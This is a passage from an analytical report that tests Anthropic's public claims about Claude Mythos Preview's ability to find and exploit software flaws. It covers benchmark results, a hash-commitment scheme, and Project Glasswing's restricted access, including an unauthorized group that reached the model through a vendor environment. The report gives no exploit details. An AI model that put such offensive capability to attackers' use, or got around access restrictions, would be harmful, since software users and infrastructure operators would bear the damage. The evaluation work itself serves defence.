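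The line about defenders was a forecast about a whole "wave" of models. The quoted passage gave no date and no way to measure whether defenders had fallen behind, so it would be difficult to prove wrong. Some public evidence made it plausible. OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex its High label in February, and Anthropic had earlier disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code in a campaign against roughly 30 organisations. This suggests models were already useful to attackers, but it doesn't establish that defenders would lose ground, since defenders could use the models too.

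Anthropic made the forecast more useful at launch. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, estimated that other companies would release comparable models within six to 18 months. People can check that estimate later, and software makers can plan around it.

"Most powerful" and "most capable" compare the model only with Anthropic's earlier ones. These claims are easy to believe but not very informative, because a company rarely builds a larger and more expensive model that is worse. Tangermann's *Anthropic Just Leaked Upcoming Model With "Unprecedented Cybersecurity Risks"* called such claims "pretty standard fare" and recalled that OpenAI's GPT-5 had fallen short of its maker's promises. "Meaningful advances" is praise that no test result could contradict, because nobody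 has defined how large an advance must be to be meaningful.

"Step change" was the strongest phrase in the spokesperson's statement. It means that a model departs from the earlier trend. To support that claim, a developer needs results from several earlier models on the same tests, and a new result well above what those results would predict. Fortune printed no such results, and the spokesperson presented the claim as an opinion by saying "we consider". The phrase also described the model as a whole and did not refer specifically to hacking.

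"Step change" also fits poorly with "meaningful advances", which could describe any ordinary upgrade. The bank Berenberg told its clients to expect "incremental advances" in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity, the three fields the spokesperson had listed, and thought the abilities under discussion were not new in principle (ShareCompare (2026)). An incremental advance is close to the opposite of a step change. Anthropic's system card for the model later described a "large increase in capabilities", a claim that outsiders could begin to test only after the launch.

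### A price tier and a country-house retreat

The open files also showed Anthropic preparing to sell the model. The draft described Capybara as a new tier above Opus that was larger, more capable and more expensive. Another file described a two-day retreat in the English countryside for the heads of European companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would attend, and the guests would hear from lawmakers and try unreleased Claude abilities. Fortune does not report that Mythos was among them. Nolan connects the retreat with Anthropic's effort to sell to large companies, and Anthropic called it one of a series.

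In this setting, "far ahead of any other AI model" looks like a sales line as well as a warning, much like parts of OpenAI's post about GPT-2. In Anthropic's defence, the draft also contained a plan to give organisations early access so that they could strengthen their code before attackers had similar models, and to share what the company learned about the risks with defenders. The company also admitted that the model was costly to run and not ready for general release, which an advertisement would probably leave out.

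This is a good reply, but it does not show that the warning was separate from selling the model, because defenders are customers too. Higgins cites Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who expected most cybersecurity companies to use Anthropic's models. Giving those companies a head start would improve security and also introduce them to a product they might later pay for. Anthropic's later decisions about whom to admit to the programme it named Project Glasswing, and on what terms, are better evidence of its priorities.

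### The fall in cybersecurity shares

On Friday 27 March, shares in seven cybersecurity companies, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Tenable, fell by between 5 and 11 per cent, Fortune later reported (Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026)). Nolan attributes the falls to investors' fear that capable AI models would reduce demand for traditional security products.

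There were other causes besides the leak. The United States was at war with Iran, oil prices were rising, and the whole market fell that day. According to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026), the S&P 500 lost 1.7 per cent and the Nasdaq composite 2.1 per cent. The Nasdaq had already lost 2.4 per cent on Thursday, before Fortune published anything, and that loss confirmed a correction, a drop of at least 10 per cent from a recent high (The Straits Times' *Nasdaq confirms correction, Wall Street slumps on Middle East uncertainty*).

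The security companies still underperformed the Nasdaq by roughly three to nine percentage points. The leak probably explains much of that gap, though not necessarily all of it, because investors were already nervous about the sector. They had also sold cybersecurity shares in February, when Anthropic released Claude Code Security, a tool that scans code for flaws. By 27 March, one fund of cybersecurity shares had lost more than 20 per cent since the start of the year, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Maliarenko and Saifutdinova.

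Several financial analysts thought the market had misread the news. Todd Weller of Stephens saw a chance to buy. Peter Weed of Bernstein expected Anthropic to restrict hackers' use of the model, which he considered the minimum for such a product. Joe Taigai, a portfolio manager, argued that a greater threat of attack should mean more work for the best security companies. His funds held shares in some of them, but the argument is sound up to a point, because companies would need more protection if Anthropic's forecast was right. Investors would have reason to sell only if they thought AI models would provide that protection more cheaply, and the quoted parts of the draft contain no such claim.

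The fall is therefore poor evidence that the model was dangerous. Tangermann wrote that the risks "appear to have been real enough" for the shares to plunge. That reasoning is circular, because most of the sellers presumably knew no more about Mythos than Fortune's readers did. The sector fell again in April, and by 21 May it was having its best rally on record, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Was Supposed To End Cybersecurity* (2026). The rally does not show that the model was harmless, for the same reason.

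### How the story changed as it spread

Fortune quoted some of the draft and summarised another part, writing without quotation marks that Anthropic believed the model "poses unprecedented cybersecurity risks". Tangermann then put those words in quotation marks and attributed them to the draft. The draft may have contained them, but Fortune's story does not establish that. Something similar happened in 2019, when the phrase "too dangerous to release" came to be treated as OpenAI's verdict on GPT-2.

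Other outlets misdescribed what had leaked. Higgins wrote of almost 3,000 documents "on the model", although many of the files were old images. RTTNews' *Cybersecurity Stocks Fall After Anthropic AI Security Report* (2026) called an abandoned file a "report from Anthropic", which sounds like a finding the company had decided to publish. The broker XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026) confused the leaked model with Claude Code Security, the tool from February. OODA Loop's *Leak reveals Anthropic’s ‘Mythos,’ a powerful AI model* described the model in its headline as "aimed at cybersecurity use cases", although the spokesperson had called it general-purpose.

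Financial Express' *What is Anthropic Claude Mythos?* reversed the warning, saying that the model "promises to address cybersecurity risks" better than any existing product and might make the security industry extinct. It also attributed the phrase "step-change" to the leaked documents and applied it particularly to cybersecurity, although Fortune reported that the phrase came from the spokesperson and described the whole model.

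The same article reported that the sell-off had wiped out about $14.5 billion. This is the sum of the unsourced losses it lists for four companies, and it includes any losses the war caused. Financial Express also put the day's loss for the Global X cybersecurity fund at a little over 2.7 per cent, while Maliarenko and Saifutdinova cite a Bloomberg figure of 6.1 per cent for what appears to be the same fund. The two figures may come from different times of day.

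### What Anthropic could have told Fortune

A holding statement is a short text that a company prepares in case news gets out before the planned announcement. It is unclear whether Anthropic had one for Mythos. Fortune contacted the company and published on the same day, so Anthropic had little time to write a statement from scratch.

Anthropic had reasons to be brief. Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, and that it decided how to launch the model after hearing from a small group of early users. So on 26 March it may not have known how it would release the model. It also could not describe unpatched flaws without helping attackers.

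But Anthropic could have named the risk without describing any flaw. It had already written the warning, and before the launch it privately told senior government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely in 2026, according to an Axios report that Nolan cites. The spokesperson may have mentioned cyber risk in remarks that Fortune left out. If not, the public learned about the danger only from a document that Anthropic would not vouch for.

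An accurate holding statement could have been as short as the one Anthropic gave. It could have confirmed that the model did much better than Opus 4.6 on the company's own cyber tests, said whether anyone outside the company had checked the results, and promised the figures by a set date. It could also have explained why organisations maintaining important software would get access first. Anthropic could have withdrawn the words "far ahead" if it thought they were too strong. It would have done better to save "step change" until it could publish the trend and the new result together.

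Anthropic also needed to have the text ready for the next reporter who asked. According to Circlo, Anthropic had no immediate answer when CNBC asked for comment on the Friday, as the shares were falling. In May, Benzinga wrote that Anthropic had "confirmed" that Mythos was far ahead of every other model in cyber capabilities, and attributed the words to the leaked draft. In the statement Fortune printed, Anthropic had confirmed only that it was testing a new model and thought highly of it.

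## Claude Mythos Preview: testing the claims made at launch

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the leaked model under its full name, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. It also published three documents with figures, test designs and a few named flaws, so outsiders could begin to check its claims.

### What Anthropic published on 7 April

The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), had the widest audience and made the broadest claims. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Much of the post describes Project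 Glasswing, the programme through which selected organisations would use the model to fix their software.

Anthropic wrote the second document, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, for security workers. In it, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the model's arrival "a watershed moment for security", but their forecast was more balanced than the announcement's. They expected powerful models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, after a "tumultuous" transition in which attackers might gain if developers released models carelessly. They also conceded that withholding details made some of their claims hard to verify.

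The third document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), devotes seven of its roughly 245 pages to cyber ability. In those pages Anthropic calls the model "a step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation". In March its spokesperson had called the model as a whole a step change. The card also concludes that "catastrophic risks remain low", but this verdict covers the dangers Anthropic assesses under its Responsible Scaling Policy, such as biological weapons and misaligned models, and not cyberattacks. According to a footnote, the decision to hold the model back did not stem from the policy. Anthropic therefore withheld the model largely because of its hacking ability, without pointing to a threshold that the model had crossed. OpenAI's High label, despite its faults, lets readers compare one decision with the next.

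### "Thousands" of serious flaws

The announcement states as fact that the model found thousands of high-severity flaws, but in the technical post Carlini and colleagues write that they are "unable to state with certainty" that the flaws are of high or critical severity. By launch day, security contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases and came within one level of it in 98 per cent. Anthropic calculated that, if the contractors agreed as often on the remaining findings, the model would have found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

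By 7 April, people had checked fewer than one in ten of the flaws behind the headline claim. The 198 they had checked were not a random sample, because Anthropic's practice was to send its reviewers the most severe bugs. The reviewers' rate of agreement on those might not apply to the rest.

Anthropic's follow-up post of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), covered 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, found that 90.6 per cent of these were real, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) as high or critical. Nearly a third of the real flaws were therefore less serious than the model had rated them.

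Maintainers, the people who look after the affected software, rated the flaws lower still. Almost five months after the launch, Garrity (2026) compared the ratings in Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. A maintainer may be tempted to play down a flaw in their own code, but they also know best whether an attacker could reach it.

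Later evidence supports the count better than the severity ratings. By 2 November, according to Anthropic, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2 per cent of them valid. The valid findings cover flaws of every severity and come from all Claude models. They include real bugs that someone else had already reported or that the maintainer may never fix. Even so, "thousands of flaws" is now well supported. "Thousands of high-severity flaws" was an estimate in April, and the announcement should have said so. The estimate was probably correct, since Anthropic projected in May that nearly 3,900 of its open-source findings would prove to be high or critical.

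The announcement's three examples also differ in severity more than a casual reader would notice. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to take an ordinary user to complete control of a machine. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a computer remotely. The third example was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Anthropic said in the announcement that automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, which makes the find impressive but does not make the flaw dangerous. The announcement omitted that the flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit, as Carlini and colleagues wrote on the same day.

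### Proving possession with a hash

Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws by launch, so Anthropic could not publish the evidence for most of its claims without helping attackers. Instead, it used a cryptographic commitment, which lets someone keep a file secret now and show later that they held it on a certain date.

The method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Anthropic used SHA-3, a public standard, in a version whose output is 56 characters long. The procedure has four steps:

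1. The developer describes the flaw or the exploit in a document and keeps the document private.
2. It runs the document through the hash function and publishes only the resulting string.
3. After the software's maker has fixed the flaw, the developer publishes the document.
4. Anyone can now run the document through the same function. If the result matches the earlier string, the developer had that exact document when the string appeared.

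This works because nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the document, so the string gives attackers nothing to use. The developer also cannot feasibly prepare two documents with the same string and later reveal whichever looks better, because for a string of this length that would take around 2¹¹² attempts, far more than any computer could make. An outsider could check a guess at the document against the string, but nobody is going to guess a long technical report word for word.

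Carlini and colleagues published 15 of these strings at launch. The strings covered, among other things, two sets of browser exploits, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography software. Anthropic promised to replace each string with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. For a flaw reported on launch day, the deadline was 20 August.

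A string proves almost nothing until Anthropic publishes the document it corresponds to. The technical post acknowledges in a footnote that the files "could be empty". A match would prove that Anthropic had the document when it published the string, but other people would still need to test whether the exploit works and how serious the flaw is. A match also can't show that the model found the flaw without human help, or that nobody else had found it first. The 15 strings are not evidence that the model found thousands of flaws.

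A hash on a web page doesn't prove when it was published, because anyone who controls the page can add it later. Readers need an archived copy or another outside record of when it first appeared. Anthropic later built a much larger ledger, with 7,349 entries by November. Each entry has a "date committed", but Anthropic warns that this date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash, so readers have to take it on trust. The ledger keeps withdrawn entries visible, which makes it harder for Anthropic to remove its mistakes unnoticed.

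### 181 exploits against 2

Anthropic could say much more about its best-known comparison because Mozilla had already patched the flaws involved. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found a set of flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, but had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

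According to the system card, Anthropic sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 groups and gave Mythos Preview five tries from each group, or 250 in all. To succeed, the model had to run its own code and copy a secret file, which a web page should never be able to do. On that basis, 181 successes would be a rate of about 72 per cent.

In the test, the model attacked a program that imitated part of Firefox but lacked the process sandbox, which keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer, and the browser's other layers of defence. Someone attacking a real Firefox user would have to get past those as well.

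Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws, which Mythos Preview picked out as the most promising wherever it started. Anthropic reported this and ran the test again without those two flaws, and Mythos Preview still beat the older models. It could use four flaws to run code, while Opus 4.6 could use one, unreliably. Four flaws against one is a better description of how much more Mythos Preview could attack than 181 successes against 2, which mostly measures how reliably it could repeat an attack.

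The Firefox test measures only how well a model builds exploits, because Opus 4.6 had already found the crashes. Carlini and colleagues also report a test of both finding flaws and exploiting them. They gave each model one attempt at each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash it caused from level 1, a basic crash, to level 5, full control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and its smaller sibling Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once, and neither reached level 5. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets, which is a low rate, though an attacker may need only one success.

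### What outsiders found

Anthropic designed and ran all the tests described so far. The best independent check was the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Two academic benchmarks followed within weeks, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gave Anthropic's account of them on 22 May. The table shows who ran each test and which protections the model faced.

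| Test | Who built it | Who ran the Claude models | Protections | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a cyber range | UK AISI | UK AISI | No active defenders, no defensive tools, no penalty for triggering alarms | 3 of 10 runs finished | 0 of 10 |
| ExploitBench | Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd | Anthropic; the builders verified the results | The engine's own sandbox was on | Code execution on 21 of 41 flaws | 0 of 41 |
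| ExploitGym | Four universities and research institutes, with help from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Anthropic | Off | 157 of 898 tasks | 15 of 898 |

UK AISI first tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. These tasks test skills separately, so the institute also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, though it averaged 22 across its attempts. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

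Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate closely. A 95 per cent interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, calculates it from the observed rate p (here 0.3), the number of runs n (10) and a constant z (1.96):

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Mythos Preview might finish roughly 11 to 60 per cent of its runs, based on the calculation (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384.

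The lead over Opus 4.6 is uncertain for the same reason. If the two models were equally good and had three successes between them in 20 runs, Mythos Preview would get all three by chance about one time in ten. The gap in average steps adds less evidence than it seems to, because most of it comes from the same three runs. Those runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, and its other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

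The AI Security Institute called Mythos Preview "a step up" in a field that was already improving quickly. It judged that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network, but the institute would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial equipment.

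In May UK AISI reported better results. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the model now finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The results probably improved because the institute had a different version of the model. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that some evaluators had used an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through development. This copy was considerably weaker than the version partners received in April. Anthropic's card describes outside tests of "an early snapshot". Two versions of different strength were therefore publicly called "Mythos", and people who compared it with its rivals could reach opposite conclusions without making a mistake. Developers can prevent this by stating which version produced each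 score.

ExploitBench gives the model a flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and many other programs, together with the patch that fixed it. The model must then build an exploit in stages. A program scores 16 separate abilities along the way, so neither a person nor another model has to judge the result. The top score, code execution, is roughly equivalent to controlling one browser tab. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the standard software, and only one did so with software of its own, on two flaws. A flaw counted if any of up to six attempts succeeded, and the builders had picked flaws that they knew or strongly suspected would allow code execution. The result therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all V8 flaws the model could exploit.

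ExploitGym is a broader test, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and a wide range of other open-source programs. Each model had two hours per flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 17 per cent of the tasks and Opus 4.6 on fewer than 2 per cent. Cheng and colleagues report that the totals rise to 226 and 36 when they include attempts in which the model got in through a flaw other than the assigned one. On that count, Mythos Preview's total is about six times that of Opus 4.6, down from about ten times. The benchmark's builders told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws permit code execution at all, so neither model could have scored 100 per cent.

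Another comparison uses Irregular's CyScenarioBench, on which GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had both scored zero. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview scored 29.2 per cent, a figure taken from a later Anthropic post, and says Irregular confirmed that the companies' figures were comparable.

### Was it a step change?

A new result counts as a step change only if it beats the earlier trend by more than the measurement uncertainty. The gap can be expressed as the number of months the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same score. The gap also has to appear in the ability named in the claim, which for the system card means both finding flaws and exploiting them.

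The evidence supports the claim about exploit building. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits, into one index and fitted a trend to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of that trend, which would not have reached its score until about November 2026. The 90 per cent interval for the lead is 3 to 13 months, and three months would be a fairly modest lead. Much of the lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, UK AISI's ranges and one of Anthropic's own benchmarks, so the result depends partly on tests that Anthropic ran on its own model.

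Nobody has shown a step change in the ability to find flaws. Epoch AI could not find a benchmark that measures this skill and is still hard enough to separate the best models. Serious flaws published by 21 large organisations rose steeply in April and May, reaching 262 per cent above the 2025 level in May. But Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and extensive searching with an older model might also have found many flaws. There is good evidence for the exploitation part of Anthropic's claim about "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", but much less for the discovery part.

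UK AISI separately tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" these two trends. The institute says it is unclear whether this is a new, faster trend. Because models from two companies beat the forecast within weeks of each other, a general speeding-up of the field seems at least as likely as a leap by one developer.

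The case is weakest for the model's overall ability. The AI critic Gary Marcus based an objection on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many kinds of tests into one measure of general ability. Such an index is the right way to check a claim about overall ability, but it can't refute a claim about hacking, because a model might improve sharply at hacking while advancing normally in other skills.

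Anthropic published its own version of that index in the system card, using hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It drew one line through its best models up to a chosen date and another through later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. Depending on the date, progress had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast. Anthropic describes the error bars as "quite large", because few of its tests were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview accurately, and it did not know whether the faster pace would last. Progress may well have sped up, but this is weak evidence of a step change, because the range is wide and depends heavily on one new model.

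Anthropic released the next model, Claude Mythos 5, in June, and Epoch AI reports that it was only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. This slightly favors a single jump in exploit building over permanently faster progress, although two months is a short time to judge by.

### How soon GPT-5.5 came close

By 30 April, 23 days after the launch of Mythos Preview, UK AISI had tested GPT-5.5 and found it comparable. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) noted that day that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it was the second model to complete a full simulated attack on a company network, which, as in Mythos Preview's test, had no active defences. GPT-5.5 finished this simulation, called The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs, the same as Mythos Preview had at first.

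This may contradict the estimate by Anthropic's Logan Graham that comparable models would take six to 18 months to appear, depending on which version of Mythos is used for comparison. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 about level with the early checkpoint but well behind the April version at building exploits, and only two to three months ahead of the old trend. Some of the first comparisons also relied on tests that could not show a gap because both models scored close to the maximum. Anthropic therefore still had a lead in June, but a smaller one than most readers would have inferred from the launch.

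Anthropic expected the lead to be temporary. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models at this level would be widely available within six to twelve months. Models that anyone can download are catching up. The AI Security Institute found in July that a leading downloadable model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the institute's narrower cyber tasks, and put it four to seven months behind the best models overall. The gap had been six to ten months for downloadable models released between January and September 2025.

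### The charge of exaggeration

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, invoked the boy who cried wolf. The comparison has some force, because Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also signed OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2, and no serious misuse had appeared by the time OpenAI released that model in full. That record is a good reason to discount how a company describes its model, but it has little bearing on test results, some of which came from a government institute in this case.

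Independent security researchers raised more specific doubts. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, argued on his blog that it was unclear how much of an advance the new models were. His post *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites AISLE, a security company that reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that were already public. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was not the only model able to spot such flaws. But because AISLE worked from published examples, it knew in advance that there was something to find. Anthropic's models had to search whole projects without being told where a flaw was, or whether there was one. Epoch AI describes AISLE's result as small models recognising several of the flaws, which falls well short of building the exploits. The result is also not very reassuring, because if cheap public models can find these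 flaws, defenders have to worry about those models as well as the restricted one.

The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a similar complaint. His project had used several AI scanners before it tried Mythos Preview, which reported five flaws. Only one was a real vulnerability, of low severity, and he saw no evidence that the model found more than the earlier tools. Epoch AI considers this real evidence that older models were already good at finding flaws. However, programmers have checked curl more thoroughly than almost any other software, so there may have been little left to find, and the episode does not show how well the model builds exploits.

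Some people argued that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and that its public release had not set off a wave of attacks. The evidence for this comparison came partly from a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview. A few weeks without such a wave also prove little, since victims can take months to notice an intrusion and may never learn what tools the attacker used.

Rivals accused Anthropic of marketing by fear, and the company did have a motive. The day after the launch, Protos' *Secret Claude model ‘better than all but the most skilled humans’* remarked that Anthropic had an obvious incentive to praise an unreleased model to the media and investors, and called it curious that the company had published professionally staged promotional material alongside the warning. But the rivals were in a weak position to complain. Schneier on Security observed that OpenAI, "not to be outdone",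 soon announced its own cyber model, which it would also withhold from the general public. The charge also concerns Anthropic's motive, which does not affect whether its figures for exploit building are accurate.

Schneier was harsher after the May update, calling the programme "a fantastic PR move" in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He blamed uncritical reporting for what he considers the false belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. His view goes further than the evidence, since Epoch AI left the question open and credited Mythos Preview with fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. His objection that Anthropic released too little detail and in effect told people "trust us" is better supported. The hashes answer it only as Anthropic reveals the contents behind them. Garrity also found a mismatch in the published records.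 Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings, while the ledger meant to let outsiders check had 202 marked as fixed.

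## Project Glasswing: giving defenders the model first

Claude Mythos Preview could build working exploits, so Anthropic had to decide who could use it. It chose staged access, giving the model first to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as good. How much this helped depends on how long the head start lasted and how many flaws people fixed in that time.

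### Partners, credits and exclusions

On 7 April Anthropic named 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain important software. IBM announced in May that it had joined. The partners were to use the model for defence, for example by searching their own code and open-source software for flaws or staging authorised break-ins.

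When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it wrote that many partners had already used the model "for several weeks". Mosk dates the launch partners' access to March. Some of them were probably using the model when the draft about Mythos leaked on 26 March.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source groups. Of the cash, $2.5 million went to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The free use presumably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because the company sets the price of its own product. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. They could buy access from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all launch partners.

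Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned from Project Glasswing, and published its first update after 45 days. It suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over such work.

Anthropic's existing terms excluded companies based in China and Russia. In September 2025, Anthropic had extended the ban to Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they operate. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' products did not get the model either. Volunteer maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme.

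On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they were chosen because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic did not name the organisations. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* lists NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, Samsung and Okta among the reported participants, but it is a weak source for such a list.

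### Strangers with access on launch day

A head start for defenders works only if attackers cannot use the model. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune (2026), which summarised the report, one member was a contractor for Anthropic. Information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company, helped the group work out where the model was hosted.

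Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model through "one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

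The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. If so, the episode did little direct harm. It is still a bad sign for the programme, because the group had reportedly kept access for two weeks and still had it when Bloomberg published its story. People who wanted the model for attacks would have had good reason to hide their access, so the lack of other reports is weak evidence that nobody else got in.

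### How the restricted stage ended

The restricted stage ended on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In April, Anthropic had written that it would release models like Mythos Preview widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs, but outsiders had no way to measure whether it had met that condition. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less capable Opus model.

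In May Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for such a release. On 2 June, seven days before the launch, it repeated that it and, to its knowledge, every other developer "have yet to develop" them. Anthropic can hardly have built and tested the safeguards in a week, so probably either they were almost finished when it published the June post, or it accepted weaker safeguards than the post implied were needed. Defenders who planned around that post had little warning of the launch.

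Anthropic could have stated what share of harmful requests the safeguards had to block and who would check this. It could also have tied the launch date to repairs, for instance by waiting until software makers had fixed a set proportion of the serious flaws. The launch came before 6 July, when the usual 90-day deadline for a flaw reported on 7 April would have passed.

Ordinary customers still did not get everything that vetted defenders got. Anthropic reported that the US government had issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both new models, but access to Mythos 5 was growing again by late August. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that more defenders could now use the model's cyber abilities through security companies, Anthropic's code-scanning product Claude Security, and the Cyber Verification Program,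 which relaxes some safeguards for security workers Anthropic has approved. The programme had previously covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

On 6 October Anthropic divided the verification programme into three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into one called Specialized Access. An emergency measure for one model had become a standing system for deciding who may use a model's full cyber abilities.

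### From 23,019 candidates to 97 patches

Anthropic published two sets of results on 22 May, one from the partners, who searched mostly their own software, and one from its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

The partners reported the larger number of serious flaws, with about 50 of them together finding more than 10,000 of high or critical severity in a month. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate lower than that of human testers. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

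Outsiders cannot check the total of 10,000. Anthropic does not explain in the update who rated the flaws, how many a second person confirmed, or how many the partners had fixed. It is also unclear whether the total includes Anthropic's own findings, since the company credits "we and our approximately 50 partners" in one sentence and only the partners in another. Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for giving so little detail, because most of the flaws were still open to attack.

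The open-source scan is easier to follow, because Anthropic reported each step from a suspected flaw to a patch.

| Step, as of 22 May | Flaws the model or a reviewer rated high or critical | Flaws of any severity |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 | 23,019 |
| Assessed by a reviewer | 1,752 | – |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 1,726 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | – |
| Reported to the maintainer | 530 | 1,596 |
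| Patched | 75 | 97 |

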